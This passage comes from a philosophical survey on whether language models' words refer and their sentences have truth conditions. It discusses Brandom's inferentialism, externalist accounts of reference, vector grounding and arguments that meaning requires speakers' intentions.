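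Brandom explains reference partly through substitution. People may infer "The Evening Star is a planet" from "The Morning Star is a planet", and vice versa. To treat two names as standing for one thing is to allow such substitutions in both directions. Substitutions of predicates may be allowed in only one direction, as from "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is an animal". Pronouns and phrases like "that city" also require anaphora, in which an expression takes its role from an earlier one. In *Pragmatism Phenomenalism and Truth Talk*, Brandom treats "refers" in the same way. "The city Ana was referring to" works like a complicated pronoun that takes its role from Ana's word.

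These devices also let people say what someone else is talking about. Suppose Luis thinks that the Prado is in Barcelona, and says "The city with the Prado has a port". Ana knows the Prado is in Madrid, so she can report that Luis says *of Madrid* that it has a port. She attributes the claim to Luis, but relies on her own commitments to substitute "Madrid" for "the city with the Prado". For Brandom, talk of representing things is intelligible because people can move between one speaker's commitments and another's in this way.

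On this account, a sentence has truth conditions if it has a role in reasoning that someone can take on by saying "That is true". "'Madrid is the capital of Spain' is true if and only if Madrid is the capital of Spain" holds because calling the sentence true commits a speaker to exactly what asserting it does. Accepting this account of "true" does not require giving up truth-conditional semantics. *Davidsonian Semantics and Anaphoric Deflationism* argues that Davidson's version of that semantics is compatible with Brandom's view of truth, although both men thought otherwise.

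If we start from reference, grounding requires a relation between "Madrid" and a city before any sentence about Madrid can be true. Brandom instead asks what speakers must do for others to rightly hold them to the rules for using "Madrid". The answer can still include a connection to the world, but that connection is made through what speakers do with whole sentences.

Truthfulness can still be a goal after this change. In *Why Truth is Not Important in Philosophy*, Brandom uses "truthfulness" to mean not asserting what one does not believe, which Evans and colleagues call honesty. But their condition for a truthful system, $S(p) \rightarrow p$ (if the system states that $p$, then $p$), does not contain the word "true" either. Brandom could accept it, and could use "true" to generalize it over every $p$ as "everything the system states is true". The condition requires that "the swatch is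 red" differ from "everyone accepts that the swatch is red", since otherwise a system could be truthful just by agreeing with everyone.

### Keeping what is correct apart from what people accept

Assertions can be correct in two ways. Ana's claim may be correct because she had good reasons for it, or because the swatch really is red. Theories that explain meaning by the conditions under which people may properly assert a sentence have trouble with the second kind of correctness. Brandom illustrates the trouble with two sentences:

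1. The swatch is red.
2. I can now properly assert that the swatch is red.

Whenever Ana can properly assert the first sentence, she can properly assert the second, so these theories give them the same meaning. But their meanings differ, because the swatch could be red even if nobody were there to say so.

Brandom separates the sentences by asking what each is incompatible with. "Rational beings never evolved" rules out sentence 2, because there would be nobody to assert anything, but it does not rule out sentence 1. Suppose instead that there is no swatch, and something is stimulating Ana's optic nerve just as a red swatch would. That rules out sentence 1 but not sentence 2, since her evidence is as good as if she were seeing a red swatch. The sentences therefore differ in content, and Brandom has shown this using only commitment and entitlement, which he is willing to treat as statuses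 that people confer on one another.

This result shows that a claim about the swatch is not a claim about anybody's opinion. It does not explain how the swatch, rather than another opinion, determines whether the claim is correct. If everyone looks at the swatch under a faulty lamp and calls it red, the content of their claim allows that they are all wrong. But so far the scoring has used only other people's claims. Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who also explains meaning through social practice, doubted that Brandom's account of objectivity succeeds. Brandom calls that doubt understandable in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*.

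His 2025 lecture gives the world a larger part. It draws on a theory by the philosopher Kit Fine, in which states of the world combine into larger states, some possible and some impossible. A coin's being made of copper cannot combine with its being an electrical insulator. A person can accept both claims about the coin, but cannot be entitled to both. Hlobil proved that implications defined by what people can be entitled to and implications defined by which states can combine have exactly the same structure:

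- In the practice, premises imply A when nobody can be entitled to accept them all and reject A.
- In the world, premises imply A when no state that makes them all true can combine with a state that makes A false.

Brandom concludes that the world has a conceptual structure, and would have had it even if nobody had ever reasoned. He says that correspondence theories of truth presuppose this claim, but that the claim is not itself such a theory.

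The match is convincing for copper, but less so for governments. For M to imply G on the side of the world, it would have to be impossible for Madrid to be the capital while the government sits elsewhere. For V to defeat the inference, adding the government's presence in Valladolid would have to make that impossible combination possible. Fine's mathematics can be set up to permit this, but it is hard to believe that the world works that way. Defeasible inferences look more like rules of thumb that people follow than a structure they have found in the world.

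The proof also leaves open which states a sentence is about. The table for Madrid would fit Lisbon, Portugal and Porto equally well, and Brandom acknowledges that matching implications do not settle such choices. (How much inference rules can fix in principle is partly a mathematical question.)

### Arai and Tsugawa's case for language models

Arai and Tsugawa propose Brandom's semantics as the theory of meaning for language models. They reject truth-conditional semantics because they think a model's sense of truth depends on its training data. Truth-conditional semantics would then imply that models produce language without meaning, which Arai and Tsugawa find counterintuitive. Bender and Koller accept that conclusion, so the argument will not persuade them. Arai and Tsugawa's stronger argument compares what Brandom's theory requires with what models do.

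The comparison is closest for inference. Older AI programs had logical rules built in and struggled with everyday inferences. A language model learns to go from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit" without anyone supplying the rule that all apples are fruit. That resembles material inference, at least in the result. Arai and Tsugawa concede a mismatch for substitution, because models do not pick out names by testing which substitutions work in both directions.

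For anaphora, they offer a visualization of BERT, an older language model. In "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", one of BERT's attention heads, which pass information between words, links "it" strongly to "that" and "pig". This is some evidence that the network tracks which noun the pronoun refers back to. But anaphora matters to Brandom because it lets one speaker take over another's commitment, and linking words within one sentence falls far short of that.

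Arai and Tsugawa next identify only three points of contact between a model and the world: the training text, human ratings, and what users type. People can change all three. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the corpus with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably be wrong about apples, as model B was about Spain. They conclude that nothing guarantees a representational relation between model and world, and that truth for a model needs another basis.

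On a consensus theory of truth, the norms of a community of speakers settle what is true. For a chatbot, the community consists of the model and the people who rate its responses. A low score from the reward model works as a sanction, much as disapproval does among speakers. Correct sentences are the ones the model ought to produce according to this process. Arai and Tsugawa extend the idea to models that rate each other with no human in the exchange.

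The consensus theory has a problem when people agree on something false. Suppose every rater believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and so prefers "Sydney" to "Canberra". If the reward model scores "Sydney" 3 points higher, the training loss for that comparison is about 0.05. If it scores "Canberra" 3 points higher, the loss is about 3.05. Training will therefore favour "Sydney". By the consensus theory, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" will then be true for the model, even though it is false and would send a traveller looking for Parliament to the wrong city.

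Whole communities have been wrong, so a defender can't solve the problem by saying that the relevant community is larger than a group of raters and includes geographers who would correct them. If the defender then appeals to what people would agree on with all the evidence and no errors, the theory becomes one about ideal conditions. Brandom thinks that approach is hopeless, because any description of those conditions is either trivial or relies on the notion of truth it was meant to explain.

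Brandom's own test also counts against the consensus theory. Compare "Canberra is the capital of Australia" with "Raters prefer 'Canberra is the capital of Australia'". The claim that nobody has ever rated a chatbot's response is incompatible with the second sentence but not the first, so the two differ in content. Arai and Tsugawa present the consensus theory as Brandom's view. Brandom explains norms through what people do, but he argues that a claim about the world is not about what anyone accepts.

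They know that Brandom has come to attribute a conceptual structure to the world, and they side with Habermas in criticizing the idea. In their view, models are best understood as systems that do not describe the structure of the world. If that is right, a model's answer about a drug dose can satisfy its raters, but it cannot be a truthful statement about the drug. Even their apple example relies on more than consensus. They describe the altered text as a way to distort truths about the world, which would be impossible if the text settled what was true.

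### Perception and action inside the practice

The practice Brandom describes includes more than talk. People look at swatches and say what colour they are, and they brake because the road is wet. *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning* treats these as matching parts of language use, with entry transitions in perception and exit transitions in action.

Brandom distinguishes three positions on how much inference contributes to content. In weak inferentialism, inference is necessary for content. In strong inferentialism, his own view, it is sufficient, but the inferential role of a word like "red" includes the step from seeing a red thing to saying what follows from its being red. In hyperinferentialism, relations among sentences are sufficient by themselves, which Brandom thinks is plausible at most for some abstract mathematical concepts.

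Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge in a note that models trained only on language may fit hyperinferentialism and not strong inferentialism. They do not think this harms their analysis, because it can be extended to models that also process images. The reply has some force for those models, but it does not help with models trained only on text. By Brandom's standard, a text-only model might grasp "prime number" in full, but not "red" or "wet".

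A parrot trained to say "red" whenever it saw something red would, in Sellars's terms, be labelling things without describing them, because it would not know what follows from their being red. A text-only model has the opposite gap. It can generate statements such as "a red light means stop" and "red things are coloured", but it has never had to tell a red thing from a green one.

A text-only model might still use "red" with its full content if it took part in a practice with sighted speakers. A person blind from birth can learn from a friend that a jumper is red, tell others, and be held responsible for the claim. Brandom's theory allows this because the rules belong to the practice, and no single speaker needs every skill the practice involves. But the model's words would then get their connection to colour from the people who hold it to those rules. What the model learned from text might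 qualify it to take part, if a model can undertake commitments at all, but would not provide that connection.

Allen has built a system in which a language model plays a modest part in the practice of giving reasons. A human expert states what they accept and reject about a subject, and the model proposes that some combination of those commitments is incoherent. The expert can accept the challenge and revise a claim, or contest it. Only the incoherences the expert accepts go into the record of what implies what. If the model proposes a spurious incoherence, the expert wastes a turn rejecting it, but Allen worries more about the incoherences the model misses.

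## The view that words inherit their reference from past use

On Brandom's theory, a text-only model can use "red" with its full content if the people around it supply the connection to colour. Externalists about reference hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the user's head, such as the word's history. If they are right, the people who wrote the training text may already have supplied such a connection, and "Madrid" in a model's output could refer to Madrid even if the model had learned almost nothing about the city.

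### Causal chains, experts and Twin Earth

Kripke and Putnam developed externalism in the 1970s, against the idea that a speaker's beliefs determine what a word refers to. In Kripke's picture, someone first names a thing, in what he calls a baptism, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. The baptism is an idealization, since few place names began with a ceremony. A child in Osaka who believes only that Madrid is a port in Italy still has a false belief about Madrid, because a chain of speakers and writers connects the child's word to people who knew the city.

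Putnam added that speakers defer to experts. If a man who cannot tell elms from beeches points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he is wrong. His word "beech" refers to beeches because botanists, and the speakers he learned it from, use it for beeches.

Putnam's Twin Earth extends the point from one speaker to a whole community. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew what the local liquid was made of, and people on both reasoned about it in the same way, yet "water" already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) hold that chemists discovered that water was H₂O and did not change what "water" meant. They therefore reject the possible objection that both communities used "water" for any clear, drinkable liquid until chemists narrowed its meaning.

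The case carries over to language models. Suppose one model is trained on everything people on Earth wrote before 1750, and another on everything their twins wrote. The two corpora match letter for letter, so if the networks start from the same random weights and go through the same training, they end up identical. Suppose both then output "The traveller's bottle contains water" about a bottle of XYZ. If externalism is right and the models' words refer at all, the sentence is false from the first model and true from the second. Whatever inferential roles the two models learned are the same, so those roles cannot explain why their sentences have different truth conditions.

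That counts against deriving truth conditions from inferential role. But it also suggests an alternative, in which a model's sentences get their truth conditions from the histories of their words.

### The false sentence about Peano

Many people doubt that a model's words refer because the model receives only strings of symbols, and the way symbols are arranged does not determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen answer with an example that builds on one of Putnam's. At a picnic, ants crawling through the sand leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment a friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. It was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, so Luke is wrong about Giuseppe Peano, an Italian mathematician. The ants are not wrong about anyone. From here the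 argument runs as follows:

1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano. Otherwise he would not have made a false claim about Peano.
2. Luke's knowledge does not explain this. He learned the name from a one-sentence article, and the only thing of substance that he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead.
3. The explanation is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" traces back to Peano. The ants do not.
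4. A model trained on the same article gets the name from the same community.
5. If the model also belongs to that community, its "Peano" refers to Peano, and when it outputs Luke's sentence, the sentence is false.

Luke can refer to Peano even if he is wrong that the man went by the name "Peano", which answers a possible objection to the second step, that he at least knows this much. If Peano's and Gödel's contemporaries had called both men "Georg Kreisel", and later writers had given them the names we use, Luke would still be referring to Peano.

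The reply to the doubt about symbols is that models receive words that people have used for particular things, rather than bare shapes, and a word can have that history whether or not its user has access to it. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If Izzy learned to converse through the screen and wrote that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, most people would take this as a mistake about Peano.

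The last step of the argument applies only if models belong to a speech community, and Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that they do. They say only that models converse in ordinary ways, which makes them more like Luke than the ants, and that the usual objections are weaker than they look.

Their claim is also about a model's words, not the model as a speaker. Kripke showed that a person can refer to someone other than the person their words refer to. In his example, two neighbours see Smith raking leaves in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One says, "Jones is raking the leaves". The name refers to Jones, but the speaker is referring to Smith. A model's "Peano" could likewise refer to Peano without the model referring to anyone.

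Mandelkern and Linzen also leave open whether belonging to a community requires some capacity for inference. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still infer "This is a tree" from "This is an elm", and a person who could infer nothing might not count as using the word. They don't think such a requirement would exclude models, since models are best at learning connections between words.

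Some such requirement looks necessary, because otherwise even a bigram model's words would refer. A bigram model picks each word based only on the word before it. Its words come from the same texts, with the same histories, as those of a large language model, but few people would say that it talks about Peano. If inference is what separates the two, then inferential role still matters on the externalist view, because it helps determine whether a word refers, even though the word's history determines what it refers to.

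### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that the history of a word's use cannot by itself determine what the word refers to. A doctor can explain why John developed paresis and José did not by pointing out that only John had untreated syphilis. We can explain in the same way why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since people on Earth have used the word around H₂O and never around XYZ. But we cannot explain in this way why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because all the water people have talked about contained oxygen, so the word traces back to both.

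Deferring to chemists may help rule out pure oxygen as a referent of "water", since chemists don't call it that, but what they count as water varies with what they are doing. They use the word in its everyday sense when they are thirsty and ask for a glass of water. In the lab, water for a warm bath that holds a reaction at a steady temperature can have any ordinary mix of isotopes, while a study of reaction rates may need something stricter. An externalist would have to explain how the rest of us defer to the right uses and ignore the others, without mentioning anything we believe or intend.

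The theory of how "water" got its reference doesn't fully explain why the word refers to the liquid and not to one of its elements. This gap is less clearly a problem for the claim that models inherit reference. People somehow settled what the word referred to, perhaps partly through the inferences they drew, such as that one can drink water and put out fires with it. A model could inherit the result without having to settle the matter again.

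It is harder to say what inheriting a word's reference involves, and Kripke is less helpful to Mandelkern and Linzen than he first seems. He thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person it came from. Someone who hears people talk about the emperor Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, say that models have no such intention and so do not inherit reference. They also hold, more generally, that words have no meaning without a user's intentions.

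Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention, if it is necessary, must be minimal, an implicit tendency to use a word in line with its history in the community. It cannot be an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, because then Luke would be referring to Gödel. Nor can it be a conscious thought about one's speech community, because small children use names without having such thoughts. Luke clearly has the implicit tendency, while ants clearly do not. Whether a model has it may depend on whether intending requires consciousness, goals or a sense of self, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave that open. They ask only that nobody hold models to a stricter standard than the one applied to children.

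Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the intention can be implicit. In their version of the story, Lucy reads about Peano on a web page and forms a concept of him, which explains why she later uses the name. If she then named an aardvark "Peano", a second concept would explain what she says about her pet. Her intention to defer consists in the first concept guiding her use of the name, and she need not be able to describe that intention. They think a model has nothing comparable, because its internal vectors record how tokens occur together, not what they stand for.

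If that is all the intention amounts to, researchers could look for something like it in a model. They could tell the model that a neighbour has an aardvark named Napoleon, then ask what the neighbour's Napoleon eats and where the emperor Napoleon died. The model might answer "termites" and "Saint Helena", and its two uses of the name might involve different internal states. These states would resemble Lucy's two concepts in the respect that matters for the aardvark example. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that both states are still only about tokens, but that objection expresses their general doubt about whether anything inside a model has content, and doesn't depend on Kripke's mention of intentions.

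One could also replace the intention requirement with a weaker condition that serves the same purpose. Grindrod (2024) notes in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that Kripke introduced the requirement to deal with people who reuse an old name for something new. Requiring only that the borrower has not started a new use would also exclude the aardvark. Models would usually meet this condition, since training pushes them to continue words as earlier writers used them. But the bigram model would too, which again suggests that history is not enough on its own.

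### Accounts that do without the intention

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, use externalism to explain how people and AI systems could share concepts, and revise it where they think it assumes a human user. One revision replaces the speaker's attitudes with a causal test. A person who knows the name "Peano" has something like a mental file of information under that name. On this test, the name refers to the dominant causal source of that information, even if much of the information is false. Likewise, an AI system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training.

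This principle helps with a problem that similarity of role left unsolved. In model B's training text, "Barcelona" replaced "Madrid" only where a writer had named Madrid as the capital. Nearly everything else the text says using "Barcelona", such as descriptions of the port and Gaudí's buildings, came from people describing Barcelona. So B's "Barcelona" denotes Barcelona, and B is wrong to call it the capital. In model C's text the names were swapped throughout. Everything said using "Barcelona" came from people describing Madrid, so C's "Barcelona" denotes Madrid, and C is right to call it the capital. In cases between B and C, reference changes roughly where Madrid becomes the larger source. The boundary is blurry, but the principle gives a reason for it. Mandelkern and Linzen's account is less clear about C, because the spelling "Barcelona" and the sentences it now appears in have different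 histories.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, while a model has a single vector for the name. Either no one person is the dominant source, or a famous boxer is, in which case a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. As it stands, the objection overlooks how transformers, the type of network behind current models, process words. Grindrod explains that a transformer starts with one vector for each token and then replaces it with vectors that depend on the surrounding words. The name can have one vector in a sentence about boxing and another in a sentence about credit. Cappelen and Dever would still have to say which information belongs to which file.

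A deeper objection is that most effects are not about their causes. The Sun is the main cause of a sunburn, but a sunburn does not refer to the Sun. Something more than a causal source must make the model's states carry information about Peano.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend models more broadly and reverse the sceptics' argument. Sceptics reason that ChatGPT does not talk about Paris because it fails to meet some condition for reference. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are far more confident that speakers use "Paris" to talk about Paris than they are of any theory of reference, and that people can also observe ChatGPT answering questions about Paris. They conclude that ChatGPT must meet whatever the condition is, and that philosophers have to work out how. On this approach, ChatGPT is evidence for externalism rather than something externalism is needed to defend,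 because externalists can explain what everyone observes.

They are right that theories of reference should fit clear cases, but it is doubtful that ChatGPT is one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that its output seems to be about Paris, but they say this is because readers supply the meaning, as a walker might on finding the ants' trail. Users would have the same impression on either this explanation or Cappelen and Dever's, so the number of users who have it does not help us choose between the two.

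Grindrod offers a more modest picture, taken from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Evans had noticed that the intention Kripke describes is not enough to preserve reference. Marco Polo meant to use "Madagascar" as his informants did, and they used it for part of the African mainland, but it now refers to an island. Evans therefore turned to naming practices, in which a community maintains a shared body of information about a thing. Producers deal with the thing directly and can add to or correct the information. Consumers only store the information and use the name. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" and can still use it to refer to him.

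On Grindrod's view, language models are consumers of every name they use. He cites tests in which pre-trained models had to sort names by kind, such as recognizing a person, a place and an organization in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS". Models as early as BERT and GPT-2 gave promising results, which is some evidence that models store the sort of information that belongs to a naming practice. The consumer view also explains what sceptics get right, because a language used only by consumers would soon lose its connection to the things it names. Evans required an intention to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

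Grindrod reaches a similar result from Ruth Millikan's theory of language, which gives intentions no role in fixing what a particular use of a word means. Millikan compares words to biological traits. People keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and this history gives each new use its function. Indicative sentences have the function of producing true beliefs. A sentence that fails to do so still has that function, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. The ants' trail has no function of this kind, because the usefulness of words doesn't help explain it. Grindrod thinks the usefulness of words does help explain a large model's output, since the model has captured the reasons why people use a word where they do. A bigram model captures very few of these reasons. The difference is one of degree, and Grindrod doesn't say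 how many of them a model must capture for its words to have such functions.

### Baggio and Murphy's rejection of the premise

All these accounts assume that words can refer to things in the world. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, deny this. As internalists, they think that words work as instructions to a person's own systems for thought and planning. In their view, people rather than words refer, and they do so by using words in sentences with something in mind. Luke's message and the ants' trail consist of exactly the same marks, but readers treat them differently because they suspect that a person with something to communicate produced one of them.

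They accept that Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is valid for names and for words like "water", but point out that it leaves out much of language. "Democracy" and "love" do not trace back to a thing that anyone could have baptized. "Here", "now" and "us" change their reference with each use, so they have no fixed reference to pass on, and it is not obvious where "here" would be for a language model. Grindrod concedes that such words need more work. Even "Madrid is the capital of Spain" contains a phrase, "is the capital of", that does not name anything one could point to. An externalist can say that speakers defer to lawyers about what makes a city a capital, as they defer to botanists about elms, but this extends the theory well beyond the cases it fits best.

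Baggio and Murphy also consider a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences. It might be as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia, and they consider it obvious that nothing would follow about whether its words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because if the two models were identical inside and only the Wikipedia model's words referred to Peano, the difference would have to lie in the history of their training text, as externalists believe. The example counts against Mandelkern and Linzen only for someone who already thinks that neither model's words refer.

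Baggio and Murphy also want to be able to judge what models write. If "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano stood for nobody, the biography's mistakes would be mistakes only under some reader's interpretation. They suggest that a model's text can be about electrons if the same text written by a person would be, even if neither the model nor its words refer to electrons. This is enough for checking the text against the facts. It also comes close to saying that the model's words inherit their reference, because what people use "electron" for still determines what the model's sentences are about.

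### Sentences that can be false

So there is a good case, at least for names, that a model's sentences can have truth conditions that their inferential role does not determine. A shared history would also supply what Block's answer to holism needed, by ensuring that models A and B use "Madrid" for the same city.

Inheriting a word's reference makes it possible to say something false with the word, but doesn't make false statements less likely. Luke's one source was wrong, and he inherited its mistake along with its reference. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Spain is" by picking at random from the names of the country's 50 provincial capitals. Each name's history leads back to a city, so all 50 possible sentences have truth conditions, but 49 of them are false. To do better than one in 50, the model must have learned something about Spain, which inheriting the names doesn't require.

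## The view that text alone cannot supply meaning

Externalists think "Madrid" in a model's output can refer to Madrid because people used the word for the city first. Some critics reply that nothing inside the model connects the word to the city. Others reply that a string of words has a definite meaning only if someone intends it to mean something, and that a model has no such intentions. Adding a camera might help connect the word to the city, but it would not by itself give the model intentions.

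### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem of how symbols inside an AI system could mean something by themselves, not only to the people who interpret them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell Harnad's example of a learner who must learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The dictionary defines each string of characters with more characters, so the learner never connects any of them to a thing such as a horse or a river.

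A training corpus offers far more than a dictionary because it records how people use words in arguments, recipes and letters as well as how they define them. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment has this richer kind of evidence. Two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one castaway. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to manage small talk but to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult or fend off a bear, because it would not know what the words were about.

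Language models often give sensible answers to such questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore change the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. The octopus then doesn't fail at anything, and the example rests on the intuition that its messages would still mean nothing except to the castaways. That intuition is not very stable. Mandelkern and Linzen's Izzy, who has known only a text screen since birth, has hardly more contact with the world than the octopus, yet seems able to make a mistake about Peano. One difference is that people talk with Izzy, while the octopus learns by eavesdropping. This would matter to Bender and Koller, who define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate.

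### Five kinds of grounding

Language models compute with vectors, and a vector is less arbitrary than a symbol, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. But something still has to connect the vectors to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem, and they find that researchers use "grounding" for five different connections. For a representation of dogs, these are:

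- **Referential grounding** connects it to dogs.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it to other representations in the same system, such as images of dogs.
- **Relational grounding** connects it to representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- **Communicative grounding** is the work two speakers do to make sure they use "dog" in the same way.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects it to a store of information about dogs.

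Only referential grounding connects a system's representations to actual dogs. A stored image or database entry is another representation, which needs its own connection to dogs. This counts against Harnad's proposal to link symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object to relying on relational grounding, which includes inferential role. They argue that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something besides coherence must explain why a system has a network that fits our world. They allow that words like "and" may be an exception.

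To separate the senses from reference, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have a representation of "dog" richly linked to barking and fur, but it would still be learning from other people's contact with dogs, as a language model does. The recordings would carry much more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this a difference of degree.

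They take their account of referential grounding from philosophical theories of how mental states come to be about things. Most of these theories set two conditions. The first is a causal connection through which a state carries information that the system uses. Smoke carries information about fire, but it represents fire only for a creature that uses it to find or avoid fires. The second is a history of learning or selection that gives the state a function, so that it can go wrong. Some neurons in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so when one fires with no edge in view, it misrepresents the scene.

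Text can provide the causal connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in the kind of causal chain that lets people talk about enriched uranium without having been near any.

Training a network to predict text does not obviously give it the right function. A network trained only on prediction has the function of predicting the next token, and where a document wrongly calls Barcelona the capital of Spain, the correct prediction is "Barcelona".

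Human feedback changes this, on their account. Developers commonly tell raters to prefer truthful responses, so training adjusts the network partly according to whether its statements match the world. Stating truths becomes one of its functions, so saying "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" counts as a failure. The network could fail often and still have this function, as a diseased heart does in Millikan's example.

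*Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what referential grounding achieves if, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, it isn't evidence of understanding. Referential grounding would do a good deal for truthfulness, since a model whose statements can misrepresent Spain can also represent it correctly.

But raters reward what they believe. Where they share a mistake, as with Sydney and Canberra, the history of training fits the function of pleasing raters better than the function of stating truths. Similarly, a frog snaps at both flies and small dark pellets, so its evolutionary history doesn't clearly settle whether it represents flies or small dark things. Coelho Mollo and Millière could point out that developers instruct raters to reward truth rather than agreement. Their case is stronger where training uses checked answers, because a program passes or fails a test whatever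 anyone believes about it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest a way for a model without such feedback to get a function of the right kind, at least briefly. A user can put several colour names and their numerical codes in a prompt and ask for the code for "cyan". Whether the answer is right depends on the colour, and the model has picked up the task from the examples. But its weights haven't changed, and one could say that the standard of correctness is the user's rather than the model's. They answer that learning from a prompt works much like a temporary round of training.

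### Sita and the bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's sentences would lack definite content even if its words had a causal connection to the world. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". Convention allows two readings, because English has one word "bat" for the animal and another for the piece of sports equipment. Sita has glimpsed the object and mistaken it for the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they naturally understand her as saying something true.

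Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, neither convention nor the audience's interpretation determines what she said, and her intention is the obvious remaining candidate. They allow one kind of exception. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, she can still report "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window", and her report gets its content from the first speaker's intention.

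Other sentences depend on their speakers in a similar way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to every sentence. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English and is about footwear in Canadian English, and any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. They conclude that a speaker's intention has to determine which language a sentence is in.

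The extension is less convincing than the example of the bat. An externalist can reply to the extension that a model's words belong to English because they came from English speakers. That reply does not help with the example, because both words spelled "bat" came from English speakers and are in the corpus.

Sita's intention can be implicit, like Lucy's when she uses "Peano". Sita has a concept for each kind of bat, and one of them leads her to say the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model has anything similar, partly because they think it encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. Older word-embedding models did work this way. Millière and Buckner explain that they gave "bank" one vector for both its river and money senses. But a transformer's vectors for "bat", like its vectors for "Muhammad", vary with the surrounding words.

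Their point about randomness is harder to answer. A chatbot usually picks each token partly at random, so it may answer the same question truly one time and falsely another. Sita also chooses among several ways of putting things, but her options all express the same thought, while a model's options are not guaranteed to.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that readers supply the meaning of a chatbot's output, but they still have to explain how people learn from it. Asked whether any mammals can fly, a model might output "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". Readers assume that "bat" means the animal because only that reading answers the question. In effect, readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, and they can learn something true this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning. They think there is no fact about what "bat" means in the output,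 and so no fact about whether the output is true.

### Convention and mechanism without intentions

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but deny that meaning requires them, even in people. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". The contestant loses the point because the sentence is false, so it must have a meaning, even though the contestant never intended to use the word "rats". Or suppose a doctor accidentally texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for the doctor's child. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

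Stone and Stojnić explain slips of the tongue through the mechanism that produces speech. A concept activates an entry in the speaker's mental dictionary, the activation spreads to related entries, and the most active entry is selected. They hold that the person utters the word selected this way, and that its meaning comes from convention and its history. "Racket", for example, is two words with different histories. The one for sports equipment goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the one for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound.

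Stone and Stojnić argue that models also select words in the relevant sense. During training, a model learns to give "racket" different vectors when it appears near "tennis" and "serve" than when it appears near "din" and "banging", because this improves prediction. They cite studies of BERT as evidence that language models distinguish word senses this way. Which "racket" a model has output would then depend on which of these internal patterns produced it.

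Sita's sentence is false on this account, as it is on the intention account. It is false because the entry for the animal produced it. The two accounts are close here, since Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a concept that leads to a word. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye require the internal state to represent bats already, while Stone and Stojnić require only that it select a word with the right history.

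Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the quiz contestant at least intends to speak English, and that this general intention gives even a slip its meaning. Stone and Stojnić compare a language model to a chess program. The program doesn't intend to follow the rules of chess, but its outputs count as chess moves because its designers made it conform to those rules.

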